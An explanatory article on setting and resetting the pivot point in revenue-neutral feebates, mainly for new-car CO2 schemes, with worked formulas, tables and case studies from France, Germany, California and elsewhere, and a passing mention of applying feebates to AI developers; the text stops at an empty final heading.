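# Setting and resetting the pivot point in revenue-neutral feebates, from cars to AI developers

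## What is a feebate, and what does its pivot point decide?

A feebate charges a fee on products that perform worse than a benchmark and pays a rebate on products that perform better. The benchmark is called the pivot point, or pivot. In the standard design, the fees fund the rebates. Governments have mainly applied feebates to buyers of new cars, and they usually measure performance by the carbon dioxide (CO2) a car emits per kilometre or mile. The French call this arrangement bonus-malus.

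Amory Lovins, Richard Garwin and Art Rosenfeld devised feebates in the 1970s, and Rosenfeld named them, according to *Feebates*, an article by Cohen and Lowe for the energy research organisation RMI. *Feebates for Fuel Economy* (DeCicco, Geller and Morrill, 1993) recounts that a federal proposal in the United States failed in the same decade because of fears that it would favour imported cars. North America's first precedent came in 1991, when Ontario added a $100 rebate to its tax on inefficient cars. France began a much larger scheme at the end of 2007.

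The same design can work outside the car market. Resources' *Decarbonizing the Power Sector* describes a feebate for electricity that gives the rebate to power firms with below-average emissions intensity. A regulator could in principle apply one to AI developers, provided someone can score their safety on a scale.

### The linear formula

The simplest feebate has one pivot and one rate:

payment = rate × (emissions − pivot)

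The rate is the money charged or paid per unit of distance from the pivot, such as dollars per gram of CO2 per mile (g/mi). A positive payment is a fee and a negative payment is a rebate. In *Potential Design, Implementation, and Benefits of a Feebate Program*, a study for California's air regulator, Bunch, Greene and colleagues (2011) give the example of a $20 per g/mi rate and a pivot of 300 g/mi, which is roughly 30 miles per gallon. The buyer of a car that emits 350 g/mi, 50 above the pivot, pays 50 × $20 = $1,000, and the buyer of a car that emits 250 g/mi receives $1,000. They estimate that the $20 rate is roughly equivalent to a carbon price of $200 per tonne.

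Some sources flip the sign, which doesn't change the size of the fee or rebate. The formula in *Feebates*, a policy summary from the International Transport Forum, subtracts the car's emissions from the pivot, so rebates are positive.

German and Meszler (2010), in *Best Practices for Feebate Program Design and Implementation*, a guide from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), warn against using miles per gallon as a feebate's unit of measurement. Suppose a scheme pays $10 for each extra mile per gallon. Improving a car from 15 to 16 miles per gallon saves about 0.42 gallons every 100 miles, while improving one from 40 to 41 saves about 0.06, and both earn $10. The second improvement earns nearly seven times as much per gallon saved. Grams per mile and gallons per mile avoid this problem.

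### What changes when the pivot moves

On a straight-line schedule, moving the pivot doesn't change the incentive to choose one car over another. German and Meszler show this with a 40-mpg car and a 15-mpg car, a rate of $18 per g/mi and two very different pivots.

| Pivot | 40-mpg car (137.4 g/mi) | 15-mpg car (366.4 g/mi) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 g/mi | rebate of $227 | fee of $3,896 | $4,123 |
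| 300 g/mi | rebate of $2,927 | fee of $1,196 | $4,123 |

(Multiplying $18 by the 229-gram gap gives $4,122; the odd dollar is rounding.) The algebra is short. Subtract one car's payment from the other's and the pivot, which appears in both, cancels:

rate × (emissions of car A − emissions of car B)

The $4,123 depends only on the rate and the gap between the cars. It would be the same even if the pivot were so high that every buyer received a rebate, or so low that every buyer paid a fee.

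The same holds for a carmaker deciding whether to improve a model. At $20 per g/mi, cutting 10 g/mi is worth $200 per car, whichever side of the pivot the car starts from, so fitting the technology pays if it costs less than that. Such improvements probably produce most of the effect of a large scheme. Greene, Patterson and colleagues (2005), in *Feebates, rebates and gas-guzzler taxes*, simulated the US market and found that a rate of $500 per 0.01 gallon per mile raised fuel economy by 16 per cent, and a rate of $1,000 raised it by 29 per cent. The vast majority of the gain came from technology rather than from buyers switching models. But Bunch and colleagues expected a scheme confined to California, which buys about a tenth of new American cars, to work mostly through buyers' choices, because it would give carmakers too little reason to redesign their cars.

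Two psychological arguments, neither backed by a measurement, suggest that the cancellation is not quite perfect. DeCicco and colleagues suggest that being on the "guzzler" or "sipper" side of the line could have symbolic value apart from the money. German and Meszler point out that most people are loss averse, meaning that they worry more about losing money than about gaining a windfall. They apply this to uncertain fuel savings. If buyers feel the same way about fees, escaping a $500 fee would move them more than gaining a $500 rebate, and the pivot's location would matter somewhat.

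The pivot certainly determines who pays and how much money is left over or missing. Between the two rows of the table, the buyers of the 15-mpg car and the 40-mpg car each save $2,700, and someone has to provide that money. Raising the pivot by one gram per mile shifts every payment by the full rate. At $20 per g/mi, in a market of one million cars a year, that takes $20 million a year out of the fund.

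A scheme is revenue-neutral when its fees equal its rebates. Many authors also require the fees to cover running costs, as Koomey and Rosenfeld (1990) already did in *Revenue-Neutral Incentives for Efficiency and Environmental Quality*. This makes little difference in practice, since Bunch and colleagues estimated administration costs in California at $4.6 to $6.5 million a year, about 1 per cent of the fees. With a single rate, fees equal rebates when the pivot equals the sales-weighted average emissions of the cars people actually buy once the scheme is running.

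*New Vehicle Feebates* (Rivers and Schaufele, 2014) distinguishes a feebate's revenue neutrality from a looser use of the term. British Columbia introduced a carbon tax and cut income taxes so that expected government revenue stayed the same. That approach needs a government able and willing to change both taxes. A feebate is revenue-neutral on its own, because fees from drivers of one kind of car fund rebates for drivers of another.

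### Whether to buy a car at all

The pivot cancels out only when a buyer compares one car with another. It counts in full when someone is deciding whether to buy a car at all, because they are comparing the fee or rebate with zero. Economists call this decision the extensive margin.

In the ICCT example, moving the pivot from 150 to 300 g/mi makes every car $2,700 cheaper, including the highest emitters, which is a 9 per cent cut on a $30,000 car. Ramji, Fulton and Sperling (2024), in *Sustainable EV Market Incentives*, assume that car sales fall by 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in prices. If price cuts raise sales at the same rate, the higher pivot would increase sales by about 4.5 per cent. Total emissions could then rise even if the average new car were cleaner. ITF lists this as a known hazard of a generous pivot, and Rivers and Schaufele cite an evaluation of the French scheme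 that found sales rose by 13 per cent after the scheme was introduced.

Rivers and Schaufele also make a theoretical comparison between the best possible revenue-neutral feebate and a tax on the damage each car does. The two produce the same social welfare in the special case where neither affects whether people buy a car at all. Otherwise, welfare depends on the level of the payments as well as the differences between them.

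Revenue neutrality does not keep total sales constant, either. Greene and colleagues modelled a fall of about 0.5 per cent in unit sales, although carmakers' revenue rose because the cars contained more fuel-saving technology. Bunch and colleagues found lower sales under every design they modelled, with industry revenue down by about 1 per cent. Their schemes had to cover running costs and the rebates on zero-emission cars that California already required manufacturers to sell, which helped raise the average price of a new car.

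### Zero bands and step schedules

Few real schemes follow the straight line. Many include a zero band, a range of performance in which a product carries neither a fee nor a rebate (Bunch and colleagues call it a "donut hole"). A California bill that narrowly failed in 2007 would have exempted about a quarter of vehicles, those with emissions near the average. The usual argument for a zero band is that buyers may accept a feebate more readily if it exempts ordinary cars. ITF adds that a band could reduce administrative costs.

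Inside the band the incentive is zero, and the result about the pivot no longer holds. Suppose the rate is still $20, but cars between 280 and 320 g/mi are exempt, and fees and rebates are counted from the edges of that range. Cars at 290 and 310 g/mi then have no fee or rebate, where the straight line would put $400 between them. Cars at 250 and 350 g/mi are $1,200 apart instead of $2,000. If the band moves up to 330–370 g/mi, the gap between the cars at 250 and 350 g/mi becomes $1,600, even though the rate hasn't changed. For a scheme with a band, German and Meszler take the middle of the band as the pivot, and moving that pivot changes which cars there is an incentive to improve.

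A step schedule, in which the fee or rebate changes only at set thresholds, is worse in their view. Imagine a fee of $1,000 on cars from 300 up to 350 g/mi and $2,000 on cars from 350 up to 400. Trimming a car from 351 to 349 g/mi saves its buyer $1,000, while cutting another from 345 to 305, a far bigger improvement, saves its buyer nothing. Carmakers do respond to such thresholds. Rivers and Schaufele cite Sallee and Slemrod (2010), who found manufacturers making small design changes to alter their fuel economy ratings, and who suggest low-friction lubricants and added spoilers as ways to get past a threshold. Governments choose steps anyway because they think buyers find them easier to understand, which was the reasoning in France.

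Two other departures from the single straight line have a similar effect. Denmark's 2007 scheme had a rate of about $50 per g/mi for rebates and $13 for fees, so the incentive to cut a car's emissions depended on which side of the pivot it was on. Some schemes give each class of vehicle its own pivot. German and Meszler describe an SUV and a passenger car that both emit 250 g/mi, where the pivot is 250 for SUVs and 200 for cars, so only the car is charged a fee. The incentive to add technology is intact within each class, but a buyer choosing between the classes sees a price difference unrelated to emissions.

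### Fee-only taxes and rebate-only subsidies

A feebate becomes a pure tax if the pivot is set below the cleanest car on sale, because everyone pays, and a pure subsidy if it is set above the dirtiest, because everyone receives a rebate. German and Meszler note that either gives the same incentive to improve as a feebate with the same rate. When they wrote, Germany had something close to the pure tax. Its charge rose in a straight line with CO2 and covered the whole range of cars, although it was due every year and was partly based on engine size.

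Most fee-only schemes cover much less. The US gas guzzler tax, which Congress passed in 1978, applies only to passenger cars that get less than 22.5 miles per gallon, and light trucks are exempt. Ramji and colleagues call it one half of a feebate. The maker of a car that gets 23 miles per gallon owes nothing and gains nothing from the tax by improving the car.

DeCicco and colleagues worked out what the rebate half would look like. They fitted a straight line to the tax, extended it to the whole market and set it to cross zero at 24.6 miles per gallon, close to the average for new cars and light trucks sold in 1990. Of the 35 best-selling models that year, 21 would have earned a rebate and 14 would have paid a fee. The Honda Accord would have earned $1,155, while the big Ford and Chevrolet pickups would have owed about $2,800 each. Fees and rebates would have balanced if nobody changed what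 they bought, but Chrysler, Ford and General Motors together would have paid a net $3.1 billion. A pivot that balances the whole fund can still leave particular companies with very large bills, and this kind of transfer, from domestic makers to importers, had killed the federal proposal in the 1970s.

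## Where should the pivot be set on the first day?

A government that starts a feebate usually wants the fees to cover the rebates from the first year. With a single rate and no zero band, exactly one pivot achieves this. Its formula is simple but depends on sales that haven't happened yet.

### The pivot that balances

Add up what every buyer pays or receives and set the total to zero:

sum over all models of [sales × rate × (emissions − pivot)] = 0

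The rate is the same for every car, so it drops out, leaving

sum of (sales × emissions) = pivot × total sales

Dividing by total sales gives

neutral pivot = sum of (sales × emissions) ÷ total sales

which is the sales-weighted average. Adamou, Clerides and Zachariadis (2013), in *Welfare Implications of Automobile Feebates*, reach the same result for a market in which sales are spread symmetrically around the mean, and suggest that a lopsided market could push the pivot above or below it. The algebra doesn't need symmetry. A few very dirty cars raise the average, and the fees on them pay for the extra rebates.

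If the fees must also cover running costs, the pivot has to fall by

running costs ÷ (rate × number of cars sold)

Covering administrative costs lowers the pivot only slightly. Bunch and colleagues' highest annual estimate for California is $6.5 million. Spread over 1.5 million cars at a rate of $20 per g/mi, that lowers the pivot by about 0.2 g/mi. Their one-off start-up costs, at most $3.75 million, lower it by another 0.1 g/mi in the first year.

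Leaving electric cars out of the average is a much bigger mistake. A car with no tailpipe emissions receives a rebate equal to the rate times the whole pivot. At the 274 g/mi pivot that Bunch and colleagues use to illustrate a Californian scheme, that rebate is $5,480. In a market of 1.5 million cars, each percentage point of electric sales adds $82 million a year in rebates and lowers the neutral pivot by about 2.7 g/mi. The reference set, the cars whose emissions are averaged, has to include every car subject to a fee or eligible for a rebate.

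### Why last year's average is too lax

The formula uses sales from after the scheme begins, and the scheme changes those sales. Here is an invented example with three cars, a rate of €20 per g/km and a pivot of 140 g/km, the average emissions of cars sold the previous year.

| Car | Sales the year before | Sales in the first year | Payment per car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 g/km | 300,000 | 400,000 | rebate of €800 | €320m paid out |
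| 140 g/km | 400,000 | 400,000 | none | none |
| 180 g/km | 300,000 | 250,000 | fee of €800 | €200m collected |

With the old sales, fees and rebates would each have totalled €240 million. With the new sales, the scheme is €120 million short because buyers switched to lower-emitting cars, as the scheme encouraged them to do. The average car sold now emits 134.3 g/km, and the pivot should have been set at that level. The buyer of the middle car would then have paid €114, and fees and rebates would each have totalled about €274 million.

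On a straight-line schedule, correcting the pivot creates little need for a second correction, even though it changes sales again. The price gaps between cars depend only on the rate, so people choosing among the three cars would choose as before. Every car costs €114 more, and some of the extra 50,000 sales would probably disappear, but if all three cars lose the same proportion of sales, the average stays at 134.3. The designer can therefore fix the rate first, forecast the mix of cars that people will buy at that rate, and set the pivot at that mix's average.

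The hard part is forecasting how buyers will respond in the first year, partly because some will change when they buy. Bunch and colleagues warn that if a government announces a feebate in advance, buyers have a reason to buy high-emission cars before the fees begin and to delay buying low-emission cars until the rebates are available. The opening months would then bring in unusually few fees and pay out unusually many rebates. Sales in the last months before the start would also be a poor guide to average emissions, since the cars sold then would emit more than normal. Adamou and colleagues add that buyers who think a scheme is temporary will hurry to collect the rebate. Petrol prices also shift demand, as a brief on a Californian feebate from the Institute of Transportation Studies points out, and a feebate's designers can't control them.

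Adamou and colleagues say that designers of European car taxes typically underestimated how strongly buyers would respond, and that this cost the Dutch, Irish and French treasuries significant revenue.

### Neutral pivots in a German simulation

Adamou and colleagues tried to predict the response for Germany, which had no feebate. They estimated demand from German car sales between 2002 and 2008, then simulated a feebate in the 2008 market, letting carmakers change their prices but not their cars. New cars that year averaged 164 g/km of CO2. For each feebate rate, they looked for the pivot that would leave public revenue unchanged.

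| Rate (€ per g/km) | Pivot reported as neutral (g/km) | Implied average of cars sold (g/km) | Change in total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 135.2 | about 157 | −0.8% |
| 20 | 132.7 | about 151 | −1.6% |
| 30 | 130.2 | about 146 | −2.5% |
| 40 | 127.7 | about 141 | −3.3% |

The third column is calculated from the emission savings they report and their assumption that a car travels 200,000 km in its life. It should match the second column but is 13 to 22 grams higher, probably because their definition of neutrality includes value-added tax (VAT). They express changes in government revenue as percentages of roughly €11 billion, the VAT on new cars in 2008. People who switch to smaller, cheaper cars pay less VAT, and people who don't buy a car pay none, so the fees must exceed the rebates to make up the loss. If the fees only had to pay for the rebates, the neutral pivots would be close to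 the third column.

On either definition, the neutral pivot is below the old average and falls as the rate rises. The third column also shows roughly what starting at 164 would cost. At the €10 rate, the pivot would be about 7 grams too high and the scheme would lose around €200 million in its first year. At €40, it would be about 23 grams too high and the loss would be around €2.6 billion. Quadrupling the rate makes the deficit about thirteen times as large because more buyers switch and each gram costs the fund four times as much. A government that can't forecast buyers' response well therefore has good reason to start with a low rate.

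These numbers depend heavily on the demand model. Adamou and colleagues estimated three models from the same sales data. A 1 per cent price rise cuts the sales of a typical car by 2.7 per cent in the first, 12.5 per cent in the second and 19.5 per cent in the third. Part of the difference comes from how finely the models divide the market, since two versions of the same car are closer substitutes than two different cars. The table uses the model in which sales respond most to price, and the other two give higher neutral pivots. The simulation covers only the first year, before carmakers have had time to redesign their cars.

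Adamou and colleagues also question whether neutrality is the right goal. Valuing CO2 at €15 a tonne, they find that every revenue-neutral scheme they tried lowers total welfare, by €66 million at the €10 rate and €300 million at the €40 rate. A scheme with a €20 rate and a pivot of 120 g/km raises welfare by €473 million, but only because the government collects an extra €736 million, while buyers and carmakers end up €385 million worse off. Such a scheme is closer to a tax with a few rebates. Bunch and colleagues, by contrast, expect revenue-neutral feebates in California to bring a net benefit. They assume that buyers consider only the first three years of fuel savings, and they count the savings from later years as a gain to society. The German study does not include this gain. Whether a neutral pivot improves welfare therefore depends a good deal on whether car buyers really ignore most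 of the fuel they will save.

### Where the first number can come from

German and Meszler suggest setting the first year's pivot at either the average of the existing fleet or an existing emission standard. The existing average is easy to obtain and hard to dispute, but it is nearly always too lax. A forecast average corrects for this, but carmakers and ministries can argue about the demand model behind it.

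A cruder correction is to take the past average and subtract a margin. German and Meszler allow for a scheme that collects slightly more than it pays out, and RMI (2017) accepts a slight surplus to pay for administration. The margin makes sense because if the pivot is too high, someone has to lend the scheme money or buyers don't get their rebates, while a pivot that is too low produces a surplus the scheme can save for later rebates. But opponents already call feebates a tax, and a surplus helps their case.

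Carmakers already plan around emission standards, which is an advantage of using one as the pivot. For this reason, Ramji and colleagues propose using American fuel economy targets as pivots in the fee schedule. Several European pivots coincided with EU targets. Norway's 120 g/km was the EU's original voluntary target for 2012, and France's first zero band began at 130 g/km, which the EU later made mandatory.

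But the average emissions of the cars people buy can differ from the standard. The EU's 130 g/km limit initially applied to only 65 per cent of each maker's cars. American standards give credits for better air conditioning and for cars that can run on ethanol, so a fleet can comply while emitting more than the standard's headline figure. Bunch and colleagues project a Californian average of 254 g/mi in 2016, under a national standard that regulators expected to produce 250. With the pivot at 250 and a rate of $20 per g/mi, that difference alone would bring in $80 per car. A standard covering a whole continent can also be far from the average in one country, and a country whose buyers prefer small cars would begin with a deficit.

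Another option is to use a percentile of sales. *California Feebate* (Jenn and Sperling, 2017) sets thresholds at percentiles, separately for cars and trucks, so that the 70 per cent of buyers in the middle neither pay nor receive anything. This lets a government promise in advance roughly how many people will pay a fee, but it doesn't determine how much money comes in. If the pivot is the median, half the buyers pay and half receive, but fees equal rebates only if the median equals the mean. Across the model versions in the German data, not weighted by sales, the median was 187 g/km and the mean was 196, because a minority of cars emitted far more than the rest. A pivot at the median of such a market would produce a surplus.

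Finally, a government can choose a round number. Denmark set its pivot at 150 g/km and presented it to the public as a fuel economy figure. A round number is easy to remember, and a government can use it to express an ambition, but fees and rebates will balance only by chance. German and Meszler note that neither the Danish nor the Norwegian scheme was revenue-neutral.

### Step schedules and unequal rates

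A step schedule has no single neutral pivot, because many combinations of thresholds and amounts can balance fees and rebates. France's first schedule had nine levels, one of them set at zero, so its designers had to choose eight thresholds and eight amounts.

The three invented cars show why this is awkward. Suppose cars below 120 g/km receive €800, cars above 160 pay €800 and the rest are exempt. The payments for these cars are the same as before, so the deficit is still €120 million. Lowering the upper threshold from 160 to 150 raises no money, because none of the cars falls between the two. Lowering it to 139 charges all 400,000 buyers of the middle car, which raises €320 million if they still buy it. With a straight-line schedule, the designer could close the deficit by moving the pivot 5.7 g/km.

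The alternative is to change the amounts. At the first year's sales, total fees would equal total rebates if the fee rose to €1,280 or the rebate fell to €500. Either change alters the price gap between the cars, so sales shift again and the amounts have to be recalculated. Step schedules therefore require a forecast for each band as well as for the average, and that forecast has to allow for carmakers making small changes to models to get under a threshold.

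Setting different rates for fees and rebates causes a milder version of the same problem, because the neutral pivot is then no longer the average. In the German simulation, the neutral pivot is 138.8 g/km with a fee rate of €30 and a rebate rate of €5, and swapping the two rates lowers it to 123.8 g/km.

### One pivot, class pivots or a footprint curve

Instead of using the same pivot for every vehicle, a government can set separate pivots for classes such as cars and light trucks, or let the pivot rise with the size of the vehicle. Size is usually measured by footprint, the area between the wheels (wheelbase times track width). In *Feebates, Footprints and Highway Safety*, Greene analyses feebates of this kind as a way to encourage more efficient cars without affecting what size of car people choose.

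The condition for balance changes a little. With class pivots, fees equal rebates when

sum over classes of [class sales × (class average − class pivot)] = 0

Setting each pivot at its own class average satisfies this. So does a lenient pivot for trucks combined with a strict one for cars, in which case car buyers subsidise truck buyers and the accounts still balance. With a footprint curve in the form of a straight line, pivot = a + b × footprint, the neutral height of the line is

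a = average emissions − b × average footprint

so the designer has to forecast the average size of the cars sold as well as their average emissions. The formula has a side effect too. A carmaker that enlarges a car's footprint by one unit gains the rate times b on every sale, provided the car's emissions stay the same.

The three designs differ in how strongly they encourage people to buy a different kind of car. Bunch and colleagues estimated the effect for a California-only scheme with a rate of $20 per g/mi. A single pivot would save 4.4 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2020, separate pivots for cars and trucks 3.9 million, and footprint curves 3.3 million. Under every design, about 2.4 g/mi of the average improvement came from redesigned cars. The rest came from buyers switching models, which explains the single pivot's larger savings.

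German and Meszler cite studies that put the loss from size or class adjustments much lower, at 5 to 10 per cent. The two findings are compatible because the lower figures come from models of the whole American market, where most of the improvement comes from carmakers redesigning their cars. When Bunch and colleagues extended their footprint scheme to the whole country, redesign accounted for 87 per cent of the improvement in 2018. Adjusting for size therefore sacrifices little of the effect in a large market, but about a quarter of it in a small market that can't influence car design. German and Meszler advise strongly against adjusting for weight, because doing so would remove the reward for building cars from lighter materials.

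The main argument for adjusting the pivot for vehicle size is fairness. A single pivot treats every gram of emissions alike, but it makes large families and tradespeople pay for needing a big vehicle, and in effect charges the companies that specialise in making them. RMI recommends separate pivots for size classes to help preserve consumer choice, and suggests that the vehicle categories in existing US fuel economy rules would be the easiest to use. The effect on carmakers may be smaller than the fairness argument implies. Bunch and colleagues sorted carmakers into six groups by region and prestige and found that no group's share of Californian revenue changed by more than about two percentage points. Rounded to whole numbers, the shares were identical under all three designs. However, such broad groups can hide large losses for individual companies, and American mass-market brands lost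 most under the single pivot.

Size adjustments can also seem unfair. Dutch buyers disliked that a large, dirtier car qualified for a rebate while a smaller, cleaner one incurred a fee, and the government announced that it would replace the size-based system with a single pivot. France kept its single pivot and added subsidies for large families. The subsidies address those families' hardship directly, but they are an additional cost that someone has to cover.

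The choice also affects how much work it will take to update the pivot as the fleet improves. With a single pivot, the regulator has one number to change, or two if cars and trucks have separate pivots. The American footprint curves produce hundreds of different pivots, but a regulator can move them all together by raising or lowering each curve. Class pivots combined with steps take the most work. The Dutch schedule had seven steps and a benchmark that varied with the class of car, so restoring the balance could mean revising dozens of numbers, and some carmaker would have a reason to contest each one.

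## Why does an improving fleet push the scheme into deficit?

A pivot that balances the fund in the first year stops balancing it once the average car sold gets cleaner. Adding up every buyer's fee or rebate gives the result for a year:

yearly deficit = rate × sales × (pivot − average emissions of the cars sold)

If the average is above the pivot, the scheme runs a surplus, before subtracting any running costs the fees have to cover.

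Suppose a market sells one million cars a year and the feebate rate is €20 per g/km. Each g/km by which the average falls below the pivot costs the fund €20 million a year. The government sets the pivot at 140 g/km, the average in the first year, and keeps it there while the average falls by 6 g/km a year.

| Year | Average sold (g/km) | Gap to the pivot (g/km) | Deficit | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
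| 1 | 140 | 0 | €0 | €0 |
| 2 | 134 | 6 | €120m | €120m |
| 3 | 128 | 12 | €240m | €360m |
| 4 | 122 | 18 | €360m | €720m |
| 5 | 116 | 24 | €480m | €1,200m |

A 6 g/km improvement costs the fund €120 whichever car improves. If a car goes from 180 to 174 g/km, its buyer's fee falls by €120, and if another goes from 100 to 94 g/km, its buyer's rebate rises by €120.

The yearly deficit rises by the same €120 million each time, but the total rises faster, because the fund pays for each year's improvement again in every later year. After n years the total is

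rate × sales × yearly fall in the average × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

which gives €1,200 million after five years and €5,400 million after ten. Leaving the pivot alone for twice as long costs four and a half times as much.

Simulations produce the same pattern. CE Delft, a Dutch research consultancy, and Cambridge Econometrics built a spreadsheet tool for governments considering a feebate. *User Guide Feebate Simulation Tool* (Schroten, Aarnink and colleagues, 2014) warns that if the pivot never moves, total rebates will rise and total fees will fall. *Fuel Economy Fiscal Measures* (Yang, 2016), a set of training slides for the tool, shows how large this shift can be with an example in which the pivot stays at 204.3 g/km for ten years while the average car improves by more than a quarter.

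| Year | Average sold (g/km) | Fees | Rebates | Balance after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 204.5 | $651m | $644m | $0 |
| 2018 | 188.5 | $432m | $1,011m | −$586m |
| 2021 | 169.7 | $261m | $1,706m | −$1,454m |
| 2024 | 149.6 | $125m | $2,909m | −$2,799m |

The shortfall over the ten years is $11.4 billion. In the second year, lost fees and extra rebates contribute about equally. By the end, extra rebates account for most of the shortfall, because fees were already close to zero and can't fall below it.

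### What makes the average fall

The feebate itself lowers the average in two ways: buyers switch to cleaner models, and carmakers improve the models they sell. In another run of the tool that Yang presents, the average falls by 38 g/km over nine years, with about a third of the fall due to buyers and two-thirds to carmakers. The carmakers' contribution grows from 1.1 g/km in the first year of change to 3.6 g/km two years later, while the buyers' contribution stays at 1.2 g/km. A small deficit in the second year is therefore weak evidence that the pivot is about right.

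But the average also falls for reasons unrelated to the scheme, and the fund loses just as much money when it does. Emission standards are probably the most important of these. Bunch and colleagues project that, with no feebate at all, the standards they assume would cut the average new Californian car from 303 g/mi in 2011 to 215 in 2025. A feebate based on vehicle footprint, with a rate of $20 per g/mi, would lower emissions by only another 9 g/mi on average over those years. If California had fixed a single pivot at 303, the effect of the standards alone would by 2025 cost the fund 88 × $20 = $1,760 for every car sold. The feebate's own effect would add about $180. (Their simulated schemes avoid this because the model changes the pivot from year to year.)

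Fuel prices also affect the deficit. According to German and Meszler, the emissions of new cars in the European Union fell by about 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007, then by 3.1 per cent in 2008, when fuel prices peaked. In the invented market, a 1 per cent fall from 140 g/km costs the scheme €28 million a year and a 3.1 per cent fall costs it €87 million. France and Ireland also introduced new car taxes based on CO2 in 2008, which may have contributed to that year's fall, but France had only 14 per cent of the EU market and Ireland far less.

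Electric cars can lower average emissions faster than any improvement to petrol cars. When a buyer chooses an electric car instead of one that emits 140 g/km, the average falls by about as much as if 23 other cars had each improved by 6 g/km. Governments often promote electric cars through separate policies, such as California's requirement that manufacturers sell them, so a feebate fund can end up paying rebates on cars sold because of another programme.

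California had no feebate in operation from 2010 to 2015, but the cars sold there improved enough to have put a schedule out of date. Jenn and Sperling calculated the fuel economy thresholds for the bottom and top 15 per cent of passenger cars in each of those years. The bottom threshold was 28.5 miles per gallon in 2010, and by 2015 fewer than 10 per cent of cars sold were below that level. The top threshold rose from 36.4 to 42.5 miles per gallon over the same period. If California had started a scheme with the 2010 thresholds and kept them, it would have lost at least a third of its fee payers within five years, and more than 15 per cent of buyers would have been collecting rebates.

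When a scheme is operating, it's hard to say how much of the improvement it caused. Schroten and colleagues collected three evaluations of the Dutch bonus-malus, which began in 2006 and was also meant to balance. The average new car's fuel efficiency improved by about 1 per cent a year. PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, attributed a fifth of that to the scheme, while the consultancy MMG Advies attributed between half and all of it. The scheme lost €42 million in its first eighteen months. For Sweden's CO2-based annual car tax, they cite an estimate that it caused 0.57 g/km of a 1.54 g/km fall in emissions.

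If PBL's figure of one fifth applied to the invented market, the scheme would cause 1.2 grams of the 6-gram annual fall in the average, and other factors would cause 4.8. Improvements that would have happened anyway would then account for €960 million of the €1,200 million deficit. The other €240 million would come from the scheme's own effect, but a scheme with the same rate and a balanced pivot would have given buyers and carmakers the same incentives without a deficit. The whole deficit is therefore a transfer from whoever covers it to people who buy cars.

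### Why the deficit can exceed the forecast

When the feebate is a single straight line, the balance equation is exact if it uses the actual sales and average. A treasury has to forecast both, and its forecast can be much too low if it takes this year's sales and assumes the average will improve at the usual speed.

One reason is that an outdated pivot attracts extra buyers. In year five of the example, the scheme pays out an average of €480 per car more than it collects. If the average car costs €24,000, that is a 2 per cent price cut. If sales rise by half the percentage that prices fall, as Ramji and colleagues assume, the cut would attract 10,000 extra buyers. Even if they all chose cars with an €800 rebate, this would add only €8 million to the deficit. A 13 per cent jump in sales, like the one recorded in France, would add €104 million if the extra buyers all received the same rebate.

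Growing sales also increase the cost of each gram of gap between the pivot and the fleet's average emissions. In the simulation with the fixed pivot, the deficit before running costs rises from about $35 million per gram in 2016 to about $51 million in 2024. If the rate was constant, annual sales must have grown by almost half. Yang's figures don't separate ordinary market growth from sales caused by the rebates, but the fund has to pay for both.

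Thresholds can also make a small improvement expensive for the fund. Suppose a carmaker sells 50,000 cars a year of a model that emits 122 g/km, and cuts its emissions to 119. On the straight line, the 3 grams cost the fund €3 million. With a €500 step at 120 g/km, as in France's first schedule, they cost €25 million. The improvement lowers the average for the whole market by only 0.15 g/km, so a treasury watching only the average would hardly notice it.

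Steps can also save the fund money. If the same carmaker improves another model from 118 to 104 g/km, and there is no threshold between those figures, the fund pays nothing extra. But carmakers have good reason to choose improvements that cross a threshold. Schroten and colleagues cite the ICCT's finding that carmakers redesigned inefficient cars to finish slightly above the limit for the American gas guzzler tax.

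Some of this improvement may appear only in laboratory tests. Schroten and colleagues cite a 2013 ICCT finding that cars' real fuel consumption and emissions differed from their test results by an average of 25 per cent, and add that the gap tends to be proportionally larger for cars that perform best in the test. A feebate based on test results pays as much for a gram saved only in the test as for one also saved on the road.

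The most expensive departure from the straight line is a large flat rebate for electric cars. At a rate of €20 per g/km and a pivot of 140 g/km, the formula gives a car with no tailpipe emissions €2,800. Suppose the government pays €5,000 instead and funds it with fees averaging €263 on petrol and diesel cars. Fees and rebates balance when electric cars make up 5 per cent of the million cars sold. The table shows how the balance changes as their share grows, if the rebate, the fee schedule and the mix of other cars stay the same.

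| Electric share | Rebates | Fees | Deficit | Average fee that would restore balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €250m | €250m | €0 | €263 |
| 15% | €750m | €224m | €526m | €882 |
| 25% | €1,250m | €197m | €1,053m | €1,667 |

Total spending on rebates has grown fivefold, while the number of people paying for them has fallen by a fifth. With the straight-line rebate of €2,800, the same growth in electric sales would still have produced a deficit of €589 million, before counting any losses from cleaner petrol cars.

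Jenn and Sperling make a similar calculation for subsidies that taxpayers fund directly. In 2017 an American buyer could receive $7,500 from the federal government for an electric car, and a Californian another $2,500. At $10,000 a car, a million sales a year would cost $10 billion. This cost is proportional to sales, so Jenn and Sperling's description of it as growing exponentially holds only while sales grow exponentially. They also acknowledge that a feebate can guarantee support for electric cars only until these become a large share of the market.

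### Fleets that get worse, and schemes with only fees

If the balance equation is right, a fleet that gets dirtier should produce a surplus. Suppose fuel becomes cheap, buyers go back to larger cars and the average rises from 140 to 146 g/km. The fund now collects €120 million a year more than it pays out. This could easily happen, since fuel prices can change quickly. German and Meszler, writing in 2010, mention that oil had recently risen to $140 a barrel and then dropped to $60. A government can also produce a surplus by lowering the pivot faster than the fleet improves, as in one of Yang's examples, where the pivot falls by 3 per cent a year.

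Schemes with only fees or only rebates provide another check. Suppose every car on sale emits between 80 and 200 g/km. A pivot of 80 then makes the scheme a pure tax, and a pivot of 200 makes it a pure subsidy. The rate is still €20 and sales are still one million.

| Scheme | Pivot (g/km) | Balance when the average is 140 | Balance when the average is 116 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees only | 80 | +€1,200m | +€720m |
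| Feebate | 140 | €0 | −€480m |
| Rebates only | 200 | −€1,200m | −€1,680m |

All three schemes lose €480 million a year from the same improvement. German and Meszler conclude that neither a fee-only nor a rebate-only scheme is likely to be sustainable. That seems too strong for fee-only schemes. The tax in the table still raises €720 million after losing two-fifths of its revenue, and a government can adjust to a tax that brings in less each year. A feebate starts with zero net revenue, so the first gram of improvement puts it in deficit, and the missing money is owed to buyers who were promised a rebate.

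### What a deficit says about emissions

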